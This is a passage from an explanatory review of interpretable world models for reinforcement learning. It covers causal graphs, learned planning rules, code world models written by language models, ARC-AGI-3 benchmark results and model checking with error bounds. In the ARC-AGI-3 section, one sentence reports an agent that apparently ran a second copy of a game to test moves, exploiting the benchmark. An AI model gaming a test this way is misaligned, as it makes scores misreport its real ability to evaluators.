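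Suppose the vacuum cleaner is in square 1, which is clean, square 2 is dirty, and cleaning a square earns a reward of 1. The cleaner moves right and then sucks. Moving right changes its position. When the action is Suck, the new position influences whether square 2 becomes clean, which brings the reward. The causal chain also includes the earlier dirt in square 2, without which there would be no reward. It omits the condition of square 1, which has no causal path to this reward.

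The method produced similar chains in Build-Marine, a StarCraft task in which the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible. In one example, the agent builds supply depots when it has one barracks and no marines. The number of barracks then rises to three and later to six, and after four steps the agent has six marines. This chain matches the game's rules, since barracks require a supply depot and produce marines. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, the chain shows that the engines first change the craft's velocities and then its angle and distance from the target.

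### How accurate the graphs were

Sensible-looking chains like these are weak evidence that the graph is right. For a proper test, Yu and colleagues built an artificial environment with five state variables, one action with four options, and known equations. One variable rises by about 1 per step and another rises by 5, 10 or 20 depending on the action, so the two are strongly correlated although neither influences the other. The table shows how accurately three methods recovered the dependencies for each action.

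| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One causal graph, then influence weights | 99.3% |
| A separate causal search for each action | 97.0% |
| Influence weights alone, with every arrow allowed | 90.0% |

These scores are closer to a trivial baseline than they look. With five inputs, five outputs and four actions, there are 100 possible dependencies, but only 26 are real according to the environment's equations. If the accuracy covers all 100, a method that found no dependencies would score 74%. Influence weights alone would then get about ten wrong, and the full method fewer than one on average. The full method still has a clear advantage, but this result comes from one small environment that the researchers designed to contain misleading correlations.

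A similar error appeared in Build-Marine when every arrow was allowed. For the action of building supply depots, game time received a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots. Time was a good predictor because the agent always built more depots as the game went on. But waiting doesn't produce depots, and the learned causal graph had no arrow from time to the number of depots.

Yu and colleagues then used their model to train policies in Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), two versions of Lunar Lander, and Build-Marine. They compared it with two dense models, one of which had the same design but allowed every arrow. The causal model's learning curves were very close to those of the dense models in all four tasks. Training with the causal model was faster than training without a model in Cartpole and in Lunar Lander with discrete actions, and it reached higher rewards in Build-Marine.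 In Lunar Lander with continuous actions, all the methods earned similar rewards, although learning was steadier with a model.

This is good evidence that a sparse model can be accurate enough to train on, at least in small tasks. None of the tasks tested had more than seven state variables, and the researchers reduced Build-Marine from hundreds of variables to six. The policies also trained on rollouts of at most five steps, or ten in Build-Marine, so errors had little time to build up.

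### Two arrows that the data did not reveal

The learned graphs also lacked arrows that should have been there. In Lunar Lander with continuous actions, the program found no arrows into "resting", the outcome that the craft has come to rest. In Build-Marine, it found no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money at the next step, although workers gather the minerals that the player spends.

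Yu and colleagues plausibly attribute both cases to poor exploration. If a vacuum cleaner never leaves square 1, its position is the same in every record, so no test can show that position matters, even with a million records. The graph would have an arrow to clean₁′ from Suck but none from the position. A reader might wrongly conclude that sucking cleans square 1 wherever the vacuum cleaner is.

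The theorem that the parents don't depend on the policy doesn't rule this out, because it assumes faithfulness, and data in which an input never changes can violate that assumption. With real data, the test may also miss an influence that is weak or appears in only a few records. A missing arrow can therefore mean that there is no influence, that the agent hardly ever varied the input, or that the effect was too small to detect, and the graph looks the same in all three cases. It would help to show, next to each missing arrow, how much the input varied while the other inputs stayed about the same.

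A spacecraft comes to rest because of its speed and its contact with the ground, but the learned graph gives "resting" no parents. This is probably because the policy's 150,000 recorded steps contained few informative examples of coming to rest. Even a policy that lands every time may provide only a few such steps per landing.

Yu and colleagues go further and conclude that resting is not important to the agent's policy, because it appears in none of the causal chains. This doesn't follow, because a variable without parents can't appear in a chain that starts from an action, whatever the policy depends on. They also fitted the model post hoc, to a policy they had already trained. Resting is a source of reward in this task, so the policy may well have learned to aim for it.

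The missing arrow from workers to money is more informative about the policy, because the Build-Marine policy trained inside the learned model. In a model without this arrow, building a worker costs money and never brings any back, so the policy couldn't learn from simulated experience that workers pay for themselves. This could also become a vicious circle, in which the agent builds few workers, the data show no benefit from them, and the model gives the agent no reason to build more. The program updated the graph during training, so an earlier version may have contained the arrow, but Yu and colleagues show only the final one.

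A manager who read this graph could reasonably suspect that the agent undervalues workers, and could test this by giving the agent more workers and watching its income. But the manager would be wrong to conclude that workers don't increase income.

A better solution is for the agent to look for missing arrows itself. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for visiting states where its model is unsure which arrows exist. The agent then sets a variable to a new value and checks whether this changes the others. The model also keeps several graphs and chooses between them based on the state, since pushing a door, for example, opens it only if it is unlocked.

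Zhao and colleagues tested this in a simulated chemistry task with noise added to some of the variables. In one version with two noisy variables, the model predicted 63% of outcomes correctly, compared with 48% without the intervention checks. In another version, the checks made almost no difference. Results also varied a lot between the eight runs, so the benefit is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that interventions require resources and that an agent can never reach some states.

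### Fewer arrows or better predictions

The threshold η controls how many arrows the graph has. Yu and colleagues first associate a smaller threshold with a sparser and less accurate graph, but then write that decreasing the threshold makes the graph denser and more accurate. The theorem in their appendix supports the first claim.

Any arrow that passes a strict threshold η₁ also passes a looser threshold η₂, so the parents found with η₁ are a subset of those found with η₂. In the theorem, error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted distribution and the one based on the true parents, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. On average, this error is at least as large with η₁ as with η₂, and the difference is the information in the true parents that the stricter test rejected.

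The proof assumes that false parents add no information, but they can if they are correlated with a real parent that the test rejected. The conclusion still holds, because an ideally trained predictor never does worse on average when it has more inputs. But this applies only to situations like those in the data. For example, game time can predict the number of supply depots very well until the agent changes its policy. A denser graph may therefore predict the agent's usual experience better while describing causes less accurately.

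For Lunar Lander with continuous actions, Yu and colleagues used a threshold of η = 0.05 for the graph that explains the agent, but η = 0.4 for the model that trains one. With 9 inputs and 10 outputs, the graph has 90 possible arrows. If 60 of them correspond to no real influence, a well-calibrated test would wrongly include about 3 of those at the first threshold and 24 at the second. The readable graph and the successful training in this task therefore come from different models. In Build-Marine, both used a threshold of 0.15, so that task better supports their claim that the same model can both explain an agent and train one.

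The explanations also leave out parents whose influence weights fall below a threshold τ. Yu and colleagues consider a fairly high threshold tolerable for explanations because the parents it removes have little influence. But the policy trains on the network with all parents included, so a causal chain simplifies even the model that trained the agent.

### What the method assumes

The method needs sufficiently varied data. It also assumes that people have already divided the environment into suitable variables, that no output influences another within the same step, and that no unrecorded variable influences several recorded ones. Later researchers have relaxed each of these three assumptions, but usually one at a time.

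Some methods find the variables automatically. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a program that detects objects in Atari games, finds the parts of the game's memory that control them, and works out how their values change. A language model then names the variables. In Pong, the program found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. This removes much of the manual work, but it requires access to the game's memory. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2025) describes a method that learns separate representations of objects from observations alone, but these are unnamed vectors.

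In *CausalXRL*, a more direct successor, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) still rely on experts for the variables. They argue that attaching arrows to actions is unhelpful in games where a player controls many units at once. For instance, attacking units always damage the enemy's base, so that arrow reveals nothing about strategy. They instead connect high-level features, such as the numbers of barracks and ranged units. For each pair of features, they fit a regression model that predicts the change in one from the other while accounting for the rest. They draw an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign.

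On a task with 14 variables, this took 0.5 seconds, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two standard methods based on independence tests. Zhang and colleagues didn't time the method of Yu and colleagues, which needs only one test per pair of variables and so avoids the heaviest computation that they criticize. Zhang and colleagues are also more cautious about what their graphs mean, describing them as stand-ins for the policy's behavior that don't recover the agent's internal reasoning.

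The ban on influences within a step fails when one result of an action immediately causes another. In the warehouse, a collision ends the trip. Suppose a model treats "collided" and "trip ended early" as separate outcomes and correctly gives each a probability of 0.1 in the shortcut. If it predicts them independently, the probability of exactly one happening is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Nearly one in five simulated trips through the shortcut would then be impossible, with either a collision that doesn't end the trip or an early end without a collision.

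Many recent models keep this restriction. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) assumes no simultaneous arrows, and so does *Causal-JEPA* (2026), which also warns against interpreting attention weights as causal arrows. *D3HRL* (2025) allows causes to act after a delay of several steps, but still requires separate parts of the state to change independently. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) does allow simultaneous influences and gives conditions under which data can reveal them. One difficulty is that two independent causes of the same effect become correlated once the effect is known, so a test that holds the effect fixed can suggest a link between them that doesn't exist.

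Hidden common causes are a more serious problem for explanations because they can create false arrows. Suppose the warehouse model records whether the lights are on but not the time of day. The lights are on only in the afternoon, when the forklift is running and the probability of a collision in the shortcut is 0.2. The lights then help predict collisions even when every other recorded input stays the same, so the test adds an arrow from the lights to collisions. A manager who trusts the graph might turn off the lights, which would not prevent collisions.

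The same problem can affect the arrows from actions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) sets out when a prediction based on an action can count as the action's effect. Every action must have some chance of occurring in every relevant state, and nothing unrecorded may influence both the action and its result. The second condition holds if an agent chooses its actions based only on the recorded state. It may fail for recordings of people or other agents, who might have acted on information that wasn't recorded. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) corrects for such hidden information using observable variables related to it.

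Random actions are another remedy, because hidden variables can't influence a random choice. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly perturbed a trained policy's actions and learned a simple causal model of how the perturbations changed the total reward. They used the model to find biases and failures in policies for swinging a pendulum and playing robot table tennis.

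Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, studied groups of agents whose intentions are a hidden common cause. They replaced a share σ of the agents' usual behavior with random actions, and errors in the learned graph fell as σ increased. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also predicted better when the agents changed their behavior, but only because random actions improved both. Among models with the same σ, the relationship disappeared, and a model without a graph predicted as well as one with a graph. The graph helped only when the agents could see just part of the environment or when its layout changed, and a deliberately corrupted graph was worse than none.

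## Learning the dynamics as rules and programs

In the causal model of Yu and colleagues, a person can see that the vacuum cleaner's position influences whether a square becomes clean, but the equation for that influence is a neural network, which is hard to read. Other researchers write the dynamics as readable rules or computer programs instead.

### Rules with preconditions and effects

Research on automated planning usually describes an action by its preconditions and effects. Preconditions are the facts that must hold for the action to work, and effects are the facts that it changes. Everything that the effects don't mention stays the same. A rule for the warehouse might be:

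Action: take the shortcut

Preconditions: the robot is at the entrance, and the forklift is parked

Effects: the robot is at the delivery point, and no longer at the entrance

A program can infer such rules from recorded transitions, each of which consists of a state, an action and the next state. This is known as action-model learning. The effects are usually easy to find, because the program only has to compare the states before and after. The preconditions take more work. Suppose the robot has tried the shortcut from the entrance four times:

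| Trip | Forklift | Carrying a parcel | Battery full | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | parked | yes | yes | arrived |
| 2 | parked | no | yes | arrived |
| 3 | parked | yes | no | arrived |
| 4 | running | yes | yes | collided |

A cautious method keeps every fact that held in all the successful trips. After trip 1, the rule requires a parked forklift, a parcel and a full battery. Trip 2 removes the parcel from the rule and trip 3 removes the full battery, which leaves only the parked forklift. Trip 4 supports this result, since it differs from trip 1 only in the forklift.

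This method can make a rule too strict but not too lax, as long as the outcome is never random and the preconditions are a simple list of recorded facts. The robot may then reject plans that would have worked, but the plans it accepts do work. A robot that instead started with no preconditions and added them only after failures would have to hit a forklift before it learned to avoid them.

In the warehouse, however, the outcome is random. A running forklift causes a collision on 20% of trips, so an accurate rule would give the robot a 0.8 probability of arriving and a 0.2 probability of colliding. Many methods for learning action models can't express such a rule because they assume that each action has a single outcome.

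### Programs written by language models

Planning rules also become unwieldy in complicated environments. *One Life to Learn* tried the standard planning notation for a survival game, but the state descriptions were too large to be practical. It switched to Python, which language models also write more reliably.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* that a language model can contribute to a world model in two ways. The language model can predict the next state itself, which makes the world model as opaque as any other neural network, or it can write code that makes the prediction. In the second case, the world model is the code, which people can read and run without understanding the language model that wrote it.

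Most methods of the second kind repeat the same few steps. The language model proposes a program, and the software replays recorded transitions through it. If a prediction doesn't match the record, the language model repairs the program. Once the predictions match, the agent uses the program to plan. For the warehouse, the first proposal might be:

```python
def next_state(state, action):
    if action == "shortcut" and state.position == "entrance":
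        state.position = "delivery point"
    return state
```

This matches trips 1 to 3 but not trip 4, in which the robot collided. *OPINE-World* (2026) treats each mismatch as a counterexample that the next program must fit. Here the language model might add a rule that the robot collides if the forklift is running. The new program matches all four trips, and the agent can run it on different sequences of actions to find one that ends in a delivery.

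According to *Twin* (2026), WorldCoder (2024) introduced this pattern. WorldCoder writes Python functions for the transitions and the reward. Among the programs that match the data, it prefers one that predicts the agent can reach a reward, so the agent has something to try. If the reward doesn't arrive, the failed attempt becomes new data.

WorldCoder assumes a deterministic environment. Suppose that on a fifth trip, the robot starts from the same recorded state as on trip 4 but arrives safely. No deterministic program can match both trips, because it always gives the same output for the same input. The language model can keep repairing the program forever or add a meaningless condition that happens to distinguish the two trips.

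PoE-World (2025) replaced the single program with many small ones that each give probabilities for the next state, and multiplied those probabilities together. This let it model random events, and it learned models of Atari games. But it relied on more than 30 program-writing modules, with prompts that people had tailored to mechanics they already knew.

### Learning laws from one life

OneLife, the system in *One Life to Learn*, needs less help from people. Khan and colleagues tested it in Crafter-OO, their version of the survival game Crafter. The player gathers materials, crafts tools, eats, sleeps, and fights zombies and skeletons that move partly at random. Crafter-OO gives the game's full state as structured text with more than 100 entries, such as the player's health and the position of each zombie.

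All the data come from a single episode without rewards or goals. A player that acts at random survives only about 100 steps, so a language model plays instead, with instructions to discover as many of the world's rules as it can. Its prompt includes hints that there may be hostile creatures and that tools may require materials, but not the specific rules. The model survived about 400 steps on average, but it often failed to work out what the advanced tools require and sometimes forgot what it had learned.

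The software then finds which parts of the state changed at each step of the episode. For each change, a language model receives the states before and after, the action and a list of the differences, and writes one or more laws in Python. A law has a precondition, which determines whether it applies, and an effect, which gives probabilities for the few values it covers. Under one law, a player who has a pickaxe and uses the "do" action on stone gains one stone. Another moves each nearby zombie one step toward the player.

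Another law in the paper lets the player make a stone pickaxe out of one wood and one stone. Crafter also requires a crafting table nearby, but the language model left this condition out. The cautious method described above would have kept it, since a table must have been present whenever the player succeeded. A reader can't tell from the law's wording that anything is missing.

### How the laws combine

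Several laws may apply to the same value, and some of them will be wrong. OneLife gives each law i a weight θᵢ. If φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to the value v, the combined prediction is

p(v) ∝ ∏ᵢ φᵢ(v)^θᵢ,

where the product includes only the laws that apply in the current state and cover this value. The symbol ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose two invented laws cover a zombie's next move. The chase law favors moving toward the player, and the idle law favors staying still. If both weights are 1, the calculation is:

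| Move | Chase law | Idle law | Product | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the player | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Stay | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Away from the player | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

If the player is too far away for the chase law to apply, the prediction is the same as the idle law's. Setting a law's weight to 0 has the same result as removing the law, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1.

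OneLife sets the weights to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. Suppose the zombie moved toward the player 12 times, stayed 6 times and moved away twice. With both weights at 1, these records are about 19 times as probable as with the idle law removed. The best weights are about 0.86 for the chase law and 1 for the idle law, which reproduce the observed shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Each transition affects only the weights of the laws that apply to it, so a fight with a zombie can't change the weight of a law about crafting.

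Each law can be read on its own, but the model combines the laws to make its prediction. A person who read only the chase law would expect the zombie to approach 80% of the time, whereas the fitted model predicts 60%. A single law can also rule out an outcome. If the idle law gave every move a probability of 0 and had any positive weight, the combined probability of moving would also be 0, whatever the chase law predicted.

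The model also predicts each value independently, like the causal models that allow no influences within a step. In one of the laws, a skeleton's horizontal and vertical positions can each stay the same, increase by one or decrease by one. If these three options are equally likely for each position, the model predicts a diagonal move four times in nine, although creatures in Crafter move only up, down, left or right.

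### How good the laws were

Khan and colleagues scripted short scenarios for the game's mechanics, such as collecting stone with and without the required pickaxe, and used two kinds of measure. One of them, state ranking, tests whether the model can recognize the true next state among 7 to 11 candidates. They made each false candidate by breaking a rule, such as by giving the player the wrong tool or moving a creature far away. They report how often the model ranked the true state first, and the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/r when the true state has rank r. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 4 would give a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.58.

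State fidelity tests whether the model can generate the next state. It counts the edits needed to turn the generated state into the true one, so a state in which only the player's health is wrong has a distance of 1. The results are averages over ten trials.

| Model | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
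| PoE-World's way of fitting weights | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife without fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

OneLife had a better mean reciprocal rank than the PoE-World baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios. The original PoE-World can't run in Crafter-OO, so Khan and colleagues gave the baseline OneLife's exploration and laws, which makes the comparison fairly strict. WorldCoder did worse than chance at ranking, probably because a deterministic program predicts only one state and gives the true state zero probability if a single entry differs.

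OneLife is the best of these models at ranking, but it still ranked the true state first less than one time in five. Its fidelity is harder to judge because few entries change in a typical step. A model that merely copied the current state might also need few edits, and the paper doesn't compare OneLife with one. Fitting the weights improved the ranking but not the fidelity.

They also compared pairs of plans by running them inside the model, such as making a sword before fighting two zombies versus fighting right away. The model ranked the better plan higher in all three pairs, but this is weak evidence because guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The model also underestimated the benefit of the sword. Making it first led to twice as much damage per second as fighting right away in the real game, but only about 1.2 times as much in the model.

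### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, is a harder test of whether an agent can discover rules. The agent sees a 64×64 grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions, but gets no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people who were also new to the game. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as they did. The best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

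*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) tests an agent that writes a Python model of each game as it plays. The agent replays all its past actions through the model after every change, simplifies the code when prompted, and uses the model to plan. It also has a tool that stops a plan when a prediction fails. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1% on average. With GPT-5.4, it fully solved 8 and averaged 41.3%.

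Results varied widely between runs. On one game, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 only 57.8%. Rodionov discarded results from earlier versions of the test that agents could exploit. One agent had apparently started a second copy of a game and used it to try moves, which gave it a perfect simulator without any modeling.

These scores don't show how much the executable model contributed, because every agent had one. Rodionov (July 2026) therefore compared four versions of a simpler agent in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. The textual version kept only a written description of the game. The executable version also had to maintain a program, and the simplified version received regular prompts to make that program simpler and more general. The verified version added exact replay, templates and a fixed structure for the code. All four could write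 and run code at any time. The table shows their average scores on the 25 public games, by language model and reasoning effort.

| Setting | Textual | Executable | Simplified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

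The verified version came first in every setting, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many weighted tokens as the textual version. Requiring a program without simplification or verification lowered the score in three of the four settings. Adding simplification then raised it in three settings. A better language model or more reasoning effort often made a bigger difference than the choice of version.

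Each agent played each game only once, so luck in a single game can move an average by up to 4 points. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verified version beat the textual one by only 2.3 points, even though it scored 4.8% on one game where the textual version scored 90.6%. The consistent ranking is therefore more convincing than the size of any one lead. But the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of replay, because the templates and fixed structure may have helped too.

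Rodionov then tested the textual and verified versions with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning effort, both completed all 183 levels. The verified version scored 98.8%. The textual version scored 96.0% at less than a third of the cost, and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. So a sufficiently strong language model could master these games without maintaining an executable model. But the agent is harder to understand without one, because a written description can be vague or incomplete, and nobody can run it to check it against the record.

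*Tycho* (2026) also found that an agent with a more exact model doesn't necessarily play better. Automatic repair made the programs much more exact, but the agent played worse than when it requested repairs itself.

### Newer results and games kept private

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of games and setup can affect scores. Its system, Schema, writes each game's mechanics as a program, tests the program against past observations and plans with it. Schema scored 99.0% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. When a game scored below 80%, Zeng and colleagues replayed it with a stronger model or more reasoning effort and kept the better result, which favors Schema. The public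 games are also easier than the others, which ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, keeps private to test generalization. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included information about them.

A gain like this could have causes other than the program. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold improvement to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. An executable model may likewise help partly by preserving what the agent has learned.

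Scores on the private games have since risen. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, using a standard setup in which the model selects which notes to carry forward (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.6%, and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the benchmark with a special adapter. These results show that AI systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, but it is unclear whether executable models made this possible, since nobody has published a comparison like Rodionov's on the private games.

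### Why matching the past is not enough

Rodionov's verifier replays each recorded attempt from the beginning, running the agent's actions through the program. All 4,096 cells of the grid must match the record after each step that doesn't end the attempt. A single mismatch proves that something in the program is wrong, but the test covers only the situations in the record.

In the warehouse table, the forklift, the parcel and the battery can combine in eight ways, and the four trips cover four of them. For each of the other four, a program can predict either a safe arrival or a collision, so 2⁴ = 16 sets of predictions fit all four trips. One such program predicts a collision whenever the forklift is running, and another only when the robot is also carrying a parcel. Replay can't distinguish these two programs until the record includes a trip without a parcel while the forklift is running.

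A preference for simple programs helps to choose among them. Of the 16 possibilities, only the first depends on a single fact. The principle of minimum description length makes this preference precise by choosing the program that minimizes

L(program) + L(data | program),

where L(program) is the length of the program in bits and L(data | program) is the number of bits needed to record whatever it fails to predict. Suppose there are 100 trips and a new rule takes 30 bits to state. Recording which one of the trips ended in a collision takes about 7 bits, so a rule that explains only that collision isn't worth adding. Recording which 20 trips ended in a collision takes about 69 bits, so a rule that explains all of them is.

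Rodionov's agents are prompted to replace special cases with shared rules, as a rough substitute for calculating these lengths. Requiring exact replay works against this, because the program has to account for every detail of the record, including those that don't matter. The agent may use an override in the drawing code for visual details it can't explain, but the verifier then prints a warning. These warnings also help readers see where the program copies the record without explaining it.

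A preference for simplicity can also favor a false model. After ten safe trips, the simplest program that fits the data predicts that the shortcut is always safe. Even after a collision, the shortest description may treat it as an unexplained exception, although it had a real cause. The preference works best when the data contain enough exceptions to reveal the pattern.

In random environments, exact replay can also reject a correct program. If a program assigns a collision a probability of 0.2, neither a collision nor a safe trip refutes it. OneLife therefore measures how probable the record is under the model, a test that no longer gives a clear pass or fail.

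A deterministic program predicts a whole rollout without error as long as it is correct in every situation the rollout reaches. A neural model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets through 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports programs that remained exact over whole rollouts while approximate models accumulated errors.

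Designers can test a program beyond the recorded data by trying to break it. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Agent2World*, generate models from written descriptions of an environment, then use one language model to write unit tests and another to play inside the result. They argue that a fixed set of checks misses errors that appear only in play, such as a goal the player can never reach. In one of their benchmarks, models that GPT-4.1-mini wrote in a single attempt scored 82.8% for similarity to the correct text, compared with 81.0% for the full method. But only 45.5% of the single-attempt models passed a basic validity check, compared with 93.1% for the full method, so a model can closely resemble the correct text and still not work. These tests can't reveal facts about the environment that the description leaves out, because those can come only from new observations.

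### From clean states to screens

OneLife starts from a complete list of objects and their properties, which real environments rarely provide. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to four Atari games in which important information is hidden. An existing tool reads object positions from the game's memory. A "skill file" adds the object types, the legal actions and the fixed layout, such as the walls of a maze, which the system can extract from screenshots.

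Most recorded steps show only ordinary movement, so Mind-Studio selects steps with informative events, such as objects touching, appearing or vanishing, and keeps only the values that changed. A language model then writes a single program that simulates the game. With one language model, the program correctly predicted the player's next position in Montezuma's Revenge 46% of the time. Accuracy fell to 24% without the skill file and to 8% when the language model received a few complete records instead of many short ones.

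Dong and colleagues also held one action for 8 or 16 frames in both the program and the real game and checked whether the player ended up in exactly the same place. They did this for states from the play sessions used to write the program and for states from a new session of random play.

| Game | Original sessions | New session |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 100% | 98% |
| Skiing | 100% | 69% |
| Alien | 67% | 16% |
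| Montezuma's Revenge | 51% | 16% |

In Assault, the program seems to have captured how the player moves. In the other three games, accuracy dropped sharply outside the original sessions, even in Skiing, where the program had scored perfectly on those sessions. Someone who saw only the first column would trust the Skiing program as much as the Assault program. The test is also lenient in that it ignores everything except the player's position.

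Better predictions did not reliably lead to better play. Dong and colleagues compared 56 pairs of models with different accuracy, and the more accurate model led to better play in 16 pairs, equal play in 28 and worse play in 12. One reason is that the programs are deterministic and can't represent enemies that move or reappear at random, so an action that looks safe in the program may fail in the game.

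The ARC-AGI-3 agents come closer to working from raw observations, since they have to decide which colored cells form an object. *Schema* (2026) includes this step in the program, so the agent can revise its choice of objects along with its rules, and a person can read in the program how the agent divides up the screen. But a grid of 16 colors is far simpler than the view from a warehouse robot's camera.

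### When a program is too long to read

People can follow only so much code, but there is no agreed limit, and neither Rodionov nor Dong and colleagues tested whether people could understand the programs their systems wrote. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* reports that a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, could no longer write a correct single program beyond about eight interacting rules. The limit on what people can understand may be quite different.

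A model's readability depends less on its number of lines than on how many rules a reader has to consider together. Ten rules form 45 pairs that might interact, and 100 rules form 4,950. To see why OneLife's model predicts that a zombie will approach, a reader needs only the laws that apply to that zombie at that moment, and their weights. In a single program like Mind-Studio's, the reader also has to consider the order of the rules, because an earlier collision rule may prevent a later movement rule from running.

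How many rules a person has to check also depends on the question. To explain one prediction, a person can trace the few rules that produced it, even in a very long program. To confirm that the robot can never collide in the morning, the person has to check every rule that could cause a collision and every situation in which it could apply. This can be impractical even when each rule is one clear sentence.

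Some researchers no longer have human readers in mind. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), coding agents write policies from an environment's source code. The paper defines a readable world model as one that coding agents can examine and reason about. Such an agent could also summarize a long program for a manager, but the manager would then be relying on a summary that could omit a condition, as the law for the stone pickaxe did.

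## Small abstract models with a bound on their error

Confirming that the robot never collides in the morning may involve too many rules and situations for a person to check. Software can check them all, a technique called model checking, if the model has a finite number of states. But most environments have infinitely many states because positions and speeds are continuous. Some researchers therefore compress the environment and a trained policy into a small MDP, run the model checker on it, and use a theorem to bound how far its answer can be from the truth.

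### Checking every path through a finite model

Fixing the policy removes the choice of action from an MDP and leaves a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes the usual workflow. Someone writes the system in a modeling language such as PRISM and states a property, and a model checker such as Storm checks whether the chain satisfies it.

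Suppose that each time the warehouse robot tries the shortcut, it delivers with probability 0.6, collides with probability 0.1, and otherwise returns to the entrance to try again. The probability x that it eventually collides satisfies

x = 0.1 + 0.3x,

so x = 1/7, or about 14%. This covers every possible number of retries, while a set of simulated trips would include only some of them. In a larger chain, there is one such equation for each state. A common way to solve them is to start with a guess of 0 everywhere and apply the equations repeatedly, which here gives 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and so on.

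Properties refer to labels, which are named facts such as "collided" that are true or false in each state. For example, "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions" becomes "not collided until delivered". For more complicated properties, the model checker combines the MDP with an automaton that tracks progress toward the property. One reason to want a small MDP is that this combination can be exponentially larger than the original system, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

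Many tools save computation by checking one decision at a time. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot faces an obstacle, and the tool checks that the policy never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading close to the current one. This doesn't require a world model. But a policy can pass this check at every step and still cause a collision many steps later, so checking a whole trip requires a model of the dynamics.

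### How one-step errors add up

A model checker's answer is correct for the model, but the model may be wrong. The simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh, limits the resulting error in value. It compares the same policy in two MDPs, the true one and the model, with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that in every state, the model's reward is wrong by at most ε_R and the model misplaces at most a share ε_P of the probability of the next state. For instance, a model that puts a 10% collision risk at 8% misplaces 0.02. The true value V and the model's value V̂ then satisfy

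|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_P / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, or roughly how many steps ahead matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The reward term grows in proportion to the horizon, because the same error can occur at every step. The transition term grows with the square of the horizon, because a wrong transition can occur at any step and can affect all the rewards after it.

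If ε_R = 0.01 and ε_P = 0.02, the bound at γ = 0.9 is 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9, which is 19% of the possible range of values, 0 to 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 1 + 198 = 199, which is uninformative because values can't exceed 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why it is so loose. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 2% of the total probability at every step, which adds up to 100% after 50 steps and then keeps growing. But the model can't misplace the same probability twice. After t steps, at least 0.98ᵗ of the probability is still in the right place, which is 36% after 50 steps. Their improved bound is

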